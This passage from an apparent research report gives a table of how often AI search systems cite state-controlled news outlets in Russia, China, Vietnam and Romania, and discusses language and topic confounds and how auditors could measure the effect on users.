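| Country | Citations to its outlets | Citations to state-controlled outlets | Citation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 |
| Romania | 69 | 4 | 25.64 |

Russia and China account for most of the citations to state-controlled outlets and are the main reason for the gap between 16.7% and 6.0%. In Russia, state outlets were cited less than expected from their traffic, even though Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations to them as English prompts did. Romania's very high ratio is based on four citations. When each country counts equally, the median ratio is 2.71 across the ten countries with enough data, but the confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 9.87. Carragher warns that statistical claims based on Search Arena are "difficult to defend".

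The users' questions also differed between languages. Someone asking in Russian may want to know about a new pension rule, for which a state news agency is a natural source, while someone asking in English may want to know about the war in Ukraine. To find out how much of the gap comes from language, auditors would need to ask each system the same questions, translated into each language, as Waight and colleagues did.

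A system that cites state media more often may not repeat their message. It can cite Xinhua for the government's position and then explain why critics reject it. State outlets may also appear more often because their pages are free to read. To measure the effect on users, auditors would have to score the answers as well as count the links, and then score new answers generated with the state media pages removed from the search results.
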